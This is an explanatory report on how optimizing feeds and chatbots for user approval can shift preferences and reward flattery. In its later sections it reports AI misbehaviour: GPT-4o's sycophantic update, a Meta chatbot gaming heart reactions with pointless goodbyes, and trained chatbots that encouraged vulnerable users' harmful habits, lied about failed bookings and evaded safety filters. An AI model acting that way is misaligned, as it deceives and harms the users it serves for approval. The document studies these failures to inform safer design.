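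|---|---|---|---|
| Next item only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning ahead, with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead did best when judged by users' current preferences, which are the only ones a satisfaction survey can record. Its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' original preferences. It had shifted users toward preferences that were easy to satisfy. The recommender that considered only the next item shifted them in the same direction, but less.

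The researchers applied the penalty by training the recommender to maximize the sum of all three measures, so moving users toward new preferences gained little if it raised the first measure and lowered the other two. The penalized recommender lost about 30% of the value as measured by current preferences. The penalty also worked when the researchers trained the recommender on the learned model of users, as a real platform would have to do, instead of on the users themselves.

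Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which changing users' preferences would increase the recommender's reward, so their simulation shows that recommenders can change preferences but not how often they do. A recommender that targets predicted satisfaction could have the same incentive. YouTube's learned ranking function counts satisfaction with later videos as well as the next one, so in principle it could increase its reward by making viewers easier to satisfy.

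### Styles that take time to enjoy

Samsun Knight's *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* (2026) describes a model in which enjoyment of a style first rises with familiarity and then falls. For example, a listener needs to hear hip-hop several times to appreciate it, but can also hear a favorite song so often that they can't stand it.

Two kinds of recommender do badly in this model. One accounts for the effect of familiarity but plans only weeks ahead, so it stops recommending new styles too early. The other treats engagement as a sign of fixed quality and ignores the effect of its own past recommendations. *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) describes one way the second kind gets stuck. It plays a good item until the listener is sick of it, and a poor item just often enough to confirm that it is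 poor. It never learns that a rest would make the good item enjoyable again.

The recommender's predictions can be very accurate throughout. Knight calls this a self-confirming equilibrium, because the predictions are right as long as the system keeps behaving the same way. In simulations, a moderate amount of prediction error made listeners better off, since mistakes exposed them to unfamiliar styles and gave them a break from their favorites. Large errors made them worse off. Salvador (2026), in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored*, notes that a platform could introduce variety deliberately instead of relying on mistakes, and that Knight's results come from theory, not subscriber data.

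Knight writes about engagement, but ratings can mislead a platform in the same way. Suppose a listener gives four stars to every song in a familiar style. Their ratings of an unfamiliar style climb steadily from 2.5 for the first song to 4.6 for the tenth, and stay there for the next twenty. The new style averages 3.55 after ten songs, below the familiar style, but 4.25 after thirty, above it. A platform that judged the new style by its average after ten songs would reject it, even though the listener had already come to prefer it.

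### When different people answer

An average rating can rise even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 800 viewers give an average of 4.2 stars and 200 give an average of 2.7, for an overall average of 3.9. If the 200 stop using the platform, the average becomes 4.2. Weighting the answers by each person's chance of responding would not help, because people who have left have no chance of responding.

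An average rating can also change because the mix of raters changes. Filippas and colleagues cite research on Amazon suggesting that the people who value a product most tend to buy it first, so its ratings fall as others buy it. They also cite a study of hotels that received fewer negative reviews after they began replying to reviews, perhaps because unhappy guests were reluctant to post a brief complaint that the hotel would scrutinize.

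On Netflix, a typical movie's ratings rose as the DVD aged, according to Communications of the ACM. One plausible reason is that people who seek out an old movie already expect to like it, whereas a new release also attracts people who are just curious.

### How ratings and recommendations reinforce each other

Predicted satisfaction can turn a small drift into a large one, because the platform trains its model on answers from people whom the model has already influenced. Suppose that celebrity videos begin with slightly higher ratings than documentaries:

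1. The satisfaction model predicts higher ratings for celebrity videos, so the feed shows more of them.
2. Viewers get to know the celebrities and become more interested in them, while some people who preferred documentaries leave.
3. New surveys mostly concern celebrity videos, and the remaining viewers rate them more highly than before.
4. The platform retrains the model on these answers, which widens the predicted gap between celebrity videos and documentaries.
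5. The feed shows even more celebrity videos, and the process repeats.

The average rating rises with each round, and the model may still pass tests against held-out answers because these come from the same viewers, whose standards and tastes have changed. New answers correct the model's mistakes about its current audience, but they also train it on those changed standards and tastes.

The rising score may then not show whether the videos are better, because it would also rise if viewers had forgotten what they used to enjoy or if the least satisfied had quit. The loop can also stop by itself. If viewers tire of celebrities, their ratings will fall and the model will shift toward something else, although by then it may have few recent answers about documentaries.

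### Measuring drift with old videos

Economists separate rising prices from better products by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods, assuming that a loaf of bread gives about the same satisfaction in any year. Filippas and colleagues note that online marketplaces have no such fixed basket, because no two jobs are identical. A platform with a feed can create one by showing the same videos again. Health researchers similarly ask patients to rate the same description of an imaginary patient at different times.

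Suppose a feed's average rating rises from 3.9 to 4.2 in a year. The platform has kept a set of last year's videos, which also averaged 3.9 at the time. When it shows them to new raters drawn from this year's users, the videos average 4.1.

| Videos | Last year | This year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever the feed is showing | 3.9 | 4.2 | +0.3 |
| The fixed set of old videos | 3.9 | 4.1 | +0.2 |

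The old videos have not changed, so their rise of 0.2 is drift. At most 0.1 of the feed's rise is improvement:

0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1

Even this 0.1 may not be improvement, because viewers' tastes may have moved toward the kinds of videos the feed now shows. The figure is an upper limit on improvement only if drift affects old and new videos equally and the old ones have not gained appeal with age. An old music video might gain appeal, while news clips usually lose it, which would hide some of the drift. The platform should therefore pick reference videos that don't date quickly. It also has to show them to viewers with matching interests, as it did the first time, instead of waiting for people to seek them out. Otherwise it might ask people who dislike chess to rate a chess video and mistake their low ratings for a change in standards.

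Measuring such a small gap takes a fairly large sample. If ratings have a standard deviation of one star, 3,000 answers for each of this year's two averages would give a margin of error of about 0.05 for the gap. At a response rate of 2%, the platform would have to ask about the old videos 150,000 times. A large platform could easily do this once a year, but not separately for every subject and country.

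### Raters the feed has not influenced

To find out whether the feed has changed people's tastes, the platform needs raters who haven't been using it. A random control group that spent the year on a feed without predicted satisfaction could rate the same old and new videos as everyone else. Suppose the results are:

| Raters | Old videos | New videos |
|---|---|---|
| Users of the feed | 4.1 | 4.2 |
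| Control group | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The control group's ratings of the old videos rose from 3.9 to 4.0, so 0.1 of the drift happened without the new ranking. The ratings from users of the feed moved by another 0.1. Only these users prefer the new videos to the old ones, which suggests that their tastes have changed. If the control group had also rated the new videos 0.1 higher than the old ones, an improvement in the videos would be a better explanation.

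The comparison would be misleading if more dissatisfied people had left one group than the other, so the platform should also try to survey people who have left.

Another remedy is to ask which of two videos a person preferred. If everyone becomes more generous with stars, both videos gain equally and the choice between them stays the same. Comparing new videos with old reference videos can also show whether the whole feed has improved, which comparing new videos with each other can't. If ratings of the two videos are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one star, and the new one averages 0.1 stars higher, about 53% of people would prefer it. But comparisons depend on people's current tastes, so they do not replace a control group.

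### When a change of taste is growth

The strongest objection to correcting for changes in taste is that people often benefit from them. Someone who learns to love hip-hop after years of rock has gained a source of pleasure. A platform that judged its recommendations by the listener's original tastes would count this as a failure.

Carroll and colleagues recognize the problem and don't want a system designed to keep people's preferences fixed, so they also base their penalty on how tastes would develop under random recommendations. But a random recommender might never play enough opera for anyone to acquire a taste for it, so this standard could also penalize a feed that introduced people to opera gradually and well. They describe the penalty as deliberately cautious, and accept that it will sometimes discourage harmless changes.

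Asking people whether they are glad their tastes changed helps somewhat, but their answers would reflect their current tastes. Looking at what happened to their other interests may be more informative. In the simulation, the recommender that planned ahead concentrated users' preferences in one place, whereas random recommendations left them more varied. A listener who now loves hip-hop and still rates funk highly has probably gained something, but a viewer whose ratings have fallen for everything except celebrity videos is a more worrying case. Users' ratings of a varied set of old reference videos could reveal the difference.

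Someone who has fallen in love with opera may reasonably find pop music dull, so narrower tastes are not always a loss. A platform could check whether a taste lasts after it stops recommending that kind of content. If viewers rate celebrity videos much lower after a month of seeing other things, repetition probably raised their earlier ratings a lot. But a language learner's interest can also fade without practice, so people are not necessarily better off without a taste that needs regular exposure.

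## What happened where approval scores were optimized hard

No platform has published a trial of a feed optimized hard for predicted satisfaction. The closest cases are chatbots trained on user approval, and hospitals and universities that judge staff by ratings.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a language model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI withdrew it within days.

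OpenAI trains its models to write responses that score well on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new version generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but its release checks did not test for it. The company trusted the good results over the testers' impressions, and later called that the wrong decision.

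The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The trial with users could not have settled the matter, because one of its measures was the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the model had been trained to improve. Tests of feeds have the same weakness when they count survey answers that the satisfaction model was built to predict.

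Besides using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the update changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, the model's memory of a user also made the flattery worse.

An example with invented numbers shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering reply 1 point below a frank one, while user approval scores it 2 points above. If user approval has a share w of the total weight, the flattering reply's advantage is:

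2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1

At a share of 0.2, the frank reply scores 0.4 points higher than the flattering one. If one change raises the share to 0.3, the frank reply still leads by 0.1, so engineers who test that change alone will see no problem. If a second change raises the share to 0.4, the flattering reply leads by 0.2. A feed could go wrong in the same way if its engineers test every ranking change separately.

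OpenAI's account doesn't include the weights of the reward signals or a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it doesn't show how much of the sycophancy those ratings caused. It does show that a company can optimize a model for user approval, find that users approve of it in tests, and still have to withdraw it after release.

### Hearts and goodbyes

An experiment at Meta varied how much weight a chatbot's training gave to user approval. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict whether a user of the company's chatbot would react to a reply with a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, with helpfulness weighted at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in all three. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

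| Outcome | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from users | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness, scored by another model | Baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The chatbot therefore learned to say goodbye. With the largest weight on hearts, it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

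Users gave about 100 hearts per 100,000 replies to the baseline version and 128 to the version with the largest weight. That version also produced about 2,100 more replies containing "bye." The heart model correctly predicted that hearts would increase, but the chatbot became less helpful by Meta's own measure.

The heart model had passed two sensible checks. Across ten earlier chatbots that Meta had not trained to earn hearts, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the hearts the chatbots received. Hearts were also associated with retention. Users who gave hearts to 10 percentage points more of a chatbot's replies on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. Neither check could show what would happen once a chatbot was trained to raise the score.

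Han and colleagues considered the weight of 0.1 a healthy balance. They saw no repeated goodbyes at that level, although "bye" was almost three times as common as before. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply scores well on helpfulness, so that the chatbot can't earn hearts by being less helpful.

Another Meta team used user approval less directly in training. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared replies, because user signals remained noisy even after heavy filtering. The team kept only two of the user signals it tried, predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would continue the conversation, and used them to select training examples. Seven of the eight versions released to the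 public increased engagement in week-long tests. Engagement was the goal, so the results don't show whether users were better off.

Hearts and thumbs resemble likes more than survey answers, because users volunteer them. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get a heart, and someone annoyed by a pointless goodbye may leave without rating it. A survey of randomly chosen users would reach some of those people, so it might have revealed the problem with the goodbyes. It would be less likely to reveal flattery, since participants in experiments rated flattering replies higher even when researchers asked everyone for a rating.

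### Training on users who can be gamed

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what a chatbot learns if some users reward it for harming them. Trying this on real people would be unethical, so a second language model played the users and produced their ratings. The chatbot was in effect maximizing predicted satisfaction, and the predictions were correct by definition.

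The researchers chose four settings where they expected trouble. They started with a version of Llama 3 that its developers had trained to be safe. In each round, the researchers trained it toward the highest-rated conversations and away from the lowest-rated ones.

| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user wants support for a harmful habit, such as drug use | To encourage the habit |
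| Booking | A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on actions | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | The question reveals the user's opinions | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinions |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in models from another family, Gemma 2, including one with 27 billion parameters.

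In these first tests, every user gave high ratings to harmful behavior. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users rate this way. Even when 2% did, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background information and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The background information often described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without such descriptions.

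Average ratings would hide this kind of harm. If 2% of users raise their ratings from three stars to five because the chatbot now tells them what they want to hear, and nobody else's ratings change, the average rises by 0.04 stars, which the company would see as a slight improvement. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also missed the harm. With 2% of users affected, the trained chatbot scored no differently from the original model.

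Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, which made the problem harder to detect.

The second remedy, having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, often reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. In therapy conversations and political questions, the chatbot still learned harmful behavior from borderline conversations that passed the filter. In the booking setting, it stopped lying about failed bookings and instead discouraged users from booking at all, which is harder to detect. YouTube's classifiers for borderline content could face a similar problem if the ranking weighted satisfaction heavily, because the feed would favor videos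 that pleased viewers and fell just short of the classifiers' threshold.

The study's main weakness is its artificial users. In the advice setting, those who took the harmful action always had a good experience, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. They argue that the results matter if a small minority of real people would reward harmful replies. That seems plausible, but the study doesn't measure how many would, or how consistently.

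A later study found that the outcome depends heavily on the setting. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models in versions of the therapy, advice and political settings, with half the users rewarding harm. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated those users than the others. By this measure, larger models tended to do less harm in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm) but more in the advice (+0.81) and political (+0.72) settings.

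Users who rewarded harm also rewarded safer behaviors, such as a warm tone or a more personal reply. In therapy conversations, the larger models earned high ratings mostly through these behaviors. Results differed between settings partly because the model played different roles and partly because in some settings it had to infer the user's weakness from their writing. Most safety tests given before training did not predict which models would become harmful, but a sycophancy test did, mainly in the advice setting.

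Eshuijs and colleagues also used a training method that compares several replies to the same prompt, so training could only strengthen behavior the model already showed fairly often. The earlier study picked the best 10 of 160 conversations in each round, which gave rare harmful replies a better chance of being selected. A feed is more like the earlier study, because the available videos already include rare and extreme ones, and the ranker selects whichever score highest.

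### Patients who liked their doctors

Research on patients can compare ratings with outcomes that matter more. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used a national survey of 51,946 American adults who had seen a doctor in the past year. The patients said how often their doctors listened, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and they rated their care from 0 to 10. The researchers compared the most satisfied quarter with the least satisfied quarter, adjusting for health, income, past use of care and other differences.

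In the following year, the most satisfied patients had 12% higher odds of a hospital stay and spent 8.8% more on health care. The researchers could track deaths among 36,428 people, for an average of 3.9 years, and the most satisfied had a 26% higher risk of dying (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%).

Fenton and colleagues suggest that doctors may please patients by agreeing to tests and drugs that do little good and sometimes do harm. The extra risk grew to 44% when the researchers excluded people in poor health with several chronic diseases, which is evidence against the obvious alternative explanation, that very sick people rely more on their doctors and are more grateful to them. Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012), in *Satisfied to Death*, replied that the result might be spurious and offered several methodological explanations.

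Much of the same team studied the question again in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019), which covered 92,952 people and counted deaths within the two years of the survey. They added the adjustments in stages. An odds ratio above 1 means that the most satisfied quarter were more likely to die than the least satisfied quarter.

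| Adjusted for | Odds ratio for death | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, income and other social factors | 0.91 | 0.73–1.14 |
| The same, plus self-reported health | 1.57 | 1.25–1.98 |
| The same, plus smoking, illnesses and use of care | 1.59 | 1.26–2.02 |

The link appears only in women, and only after adjusting for people's reports of their own health. One possible explanation is that some people rate everything generously. For example, a cheerful patient in fair health might call her health "good" and an ordinary doctor excellent, while a stern patient might call her health "good" only when she is really well. The adjustment treats the two as equally healthy, so the cheerful patient's higher risk of dying looks like an effect of satisfaction. The last row of the table is some evidence against this explanation, because adding a list of illnesses and visits to the adjustment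 did not weaken the link, but such a list includes little information about how severe the illnesses were.

But other studies have linked better patient experiences to better clinical outcomes, safer hospitals and less use of care. Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues (2014) review these studies in *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality*. Of the 30 studies that King, Ainley and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *Evidence on the links between patient experience and safety*, seven consistently linked better experiences to greater safety, six found no link and 17 had mixed results. None found that patients with worse experiences were safer. King and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low, and none of the studies was a randomized trial.

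On balance, the research doesn't show that satisfying patients harms them. Patients' ratings seem to contain some information about the quality of care, but too little to replace measures of whether the care works. The studies compare patients who happened to be more or less satisfied, so they can't show what happens when hospitals try hard to raise the scores.

### When ratings affect doctors' pay

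Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, ties part of hospitals' payments to a patient survey that used to ask how well staff had controlled patients' pain. KFF Health News' *Doctors Wrestle With Mixed Messages When Deciding Whether To Prescribe Painkillers* reported that hospitals often base part of doctors' pay on patient ratings too. Critics feared that doctors would prescribe more opioids to get better scores.

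Clinicians interviewed for *Clinical perspectives on hospitals’ role in the opioid epidemic* said that hospitals' focus on patient satisfaction scores had encouraged opioid prescribing. One hospital doctor recalled that everybody focused on satisfaction because nobody wanted a "not satisfied" on the pain question. Yet prescribing more opioids may not have raised the scores. In Michigan research described in HealthExec's *Prescribing more opioids won’t affect HCAHPS scores*, pain management scores averaged 69.5 where doctors prescribed the fewest opioids and 69.1 where they prescribed the most. KFF Health News mentions another study that found a small positive link, which could have had other causes.

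If the clinicians and the Michigan figures are both right, doctors changed their behavior because they wrongly believed it would raise their survey scores. Statistics on what actually raises ratings would not have predicted the damage.

Fenton and colleagues also cite evidence that doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order advanced imaging for acute low back pain. Such imaging often has little medical benefit.

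Incentives can also work as intended. *The Effects of Monetary Incentives on Physicians’ Effort and Patient Satisfaction* found that paying doctors for satisfaction raised scores by 2.8 points. Although the doctors had no instructions on how to raise their scores, they protected patients' privacy better, communicated more and encouraged patients more. The study was small and measured satisfaction rather than health.

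### Student ratings and later courses

The clearest evidence that ratings and lasting benefit can diverge comes from the United States Air Force Academy. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) examined the records of 10,534 students whom the academy had randomly assigned to professors, so good students could not choose good professors. Everyone in a course took the same exams. In mathematics, each professor marked one question for all students, so lenient professors couldn't inflate their own students' grades.

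Students also had to take later courses that built on introductory calculus, so Carrell and West could measure each calculus professor's effect on students' results in that course and, separately, in the later ones. They ranked the professors by both measures and by students' ratings of how effectively the professor had helped them learn.

| Rankings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings and results in the same course | +0.36 |
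| Ratings and results in later courses | −0.31 |
| Results in the same course and in later courses | −0.68 |

The professor whose students did worst in later courses had the sixth-best ratings. Students of less experienced professors tended to do better in that professor's own course, while students of more experienced professors tended to do better in later ones. Carrell and West suggest that the newer professors may teach more closely to the exam, while the others give students a deeper understanding. Students of a demanding professor may also develop better study habits, in which case they benefit from their own effort rather than the professor's explanations.

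The direction of this result is more striking than its size. Suppose the academy kept only the 10% of professors with the highest ratings, who would be about 1.75 standard deviations above average. Treating the rank correlation as an ordinary one, their students' expected change in later courses, in standard deviations of student performance, would be:

−0.31 × 1.75 × 0.05 ≈ −0.027

The 0.05 is the effect of a professor who is one standard deviation better than average. The loss is tiny because differences between professors have little effect on most students. The negative link may also be specific to calculus. In an earlier version that covered more subjects, Carrell and West concluded only that ratings were poor predictors of later results.

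The finding applies best to videos meant to teach. A viewer may give five stars to a physics video that makes everything seem easy and three to one that sets difficult exercises, then learn more from the second. A comedy clip isn't meant to prepare viewers for a later course, so their ratings are much better evidence of its value.

### What a ranker can't do

A feed that only ranks existing videos could have favored ones with warm endings, but it could not have written a goodbye after every turn.

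Selection also accumulates during training in a way that it does not in ranking. At each step, Meta's chatbot learned from the best of only four replies, which is very mild selection, but the training ran for about 10,000 steps, each starting from the model the previous step had produced. A ranker that picks one video from a thousand selects much more strongly each time, but if nobody makes new videos, it chooses from the same thousand the next day.

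The weight on satisfaction is often smaller as well. Facebook's "modest boost" for a high prediction sounds closer to a chatbot weight of 0.1 than to one of 0.3. The numbers aren't directly comparable, but the experiment suggests that a small weight can produce much of the gain in approval with a fraction of the downsides.

Kuaishou's recommender, OneRec, is closer to these chatbots because the company trained it against a learned reward. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* says that limited computing power allowed practice recommendations for only 1% of users, which restricted how much the system could learn from the reward. Training on the reward model still increased the number of accounts people followed by 7.3%, compared with 2.0% for training on real user feedback, while time in the app rose by almost the same amount in both cases. These figures don't establish whether people found more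 creators they liked or the system learned to exploit the reward model.

Sycophancy is harder to notice in a feed than in a chatbot. Everyone was using the same OpenAI model and its flattery was easy to recognize, so the company found out within days. In a personalized feed, each person sees different videos, and someone who gets too many flattering ones may think the platform has learned their taste.

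### Creators who copy what succeeds

Because creators make more of whatever the feed promotes, they can turn a ranker's mild selection into something more like training.

Suppose that flattery has a correlation of 0.2 with a video's ranking score. The top 10% of videos will then be about 0.35 standard deviations more flattering than average (0.2 × 1.75). If creators imitate these videos every month and the imitations are halfway between the average video and the successful ones, the average rises by 0.175 standard deviations a month. After a year it has risen by:

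12 × 0.175 = 2.1 standard deviations

The average video would then be as flattering as the top 2% were at the start. If satisfaction had so little weight in the ranking that the correlation was only 0.02, the rise would be about 0.2 standard deviations a year. The calculation assumes that creators keep finding new ways to flatter viewers, and that viewers don't get tired of it, so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

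Creators might respond to satisfaction surveys as the doctors did. Some doctors raised their scores by communicating better, which is the kind of response a platform would hope for. Others apparently did what they thought the survey rewarded, whether or not it raised their scores. Creators would have a harder time knowing what the survey rewards, because if a platform keeps survey answers private, they can only guess from the size of their audience why a video did well. If a rumor spread that the survey favored videos with tearful endings, the feed could fill up with them even if the satisfaction model ignored how videos ended.

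Predicting satisfaction also gives the platform some protection, since creators can't easily exploit a score they never see. But they can still copy what succeeds without understanding the score.

Human creators also need an audience, which limits how narrowly they can target people. This limit is loose on a large platform, where even 2% of users could support many channels.

### Videos made for one viewer

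A feed of AI-generated videos would remove most of the remaining differences between a recommender system and a chatbot. The system would no longer depend on what people had already made, could try a new variation in minutes instead of a month, and could make a video for a single person. *Recommendation as Generation* describes a system that already makes personalized videos, although predicted satisfaction is not its main reward.

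If such a system maximized predicted satisfaction, the simulated experiments would be a better guide to its behavior than any test of an existing feed. In those experiments, the chatbot identified vulnerable users from a short description or the way they wrote. A video platform may have years of someone's viewing history. It could learn that one viewer likes to hear that a diet is working and another likes to hear that their family is to blame, and make a video for each of them.

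Generated videos would also make it harder to correct the model with new survey answers, a safeguard that works when thousands of people see the same video. At Kuaishou's response rate, a video made for one person would almost never get an answer. The platform would have to group similar videos and correct its predictions for the whole group, which would miss any fault that affected only a few viewers.
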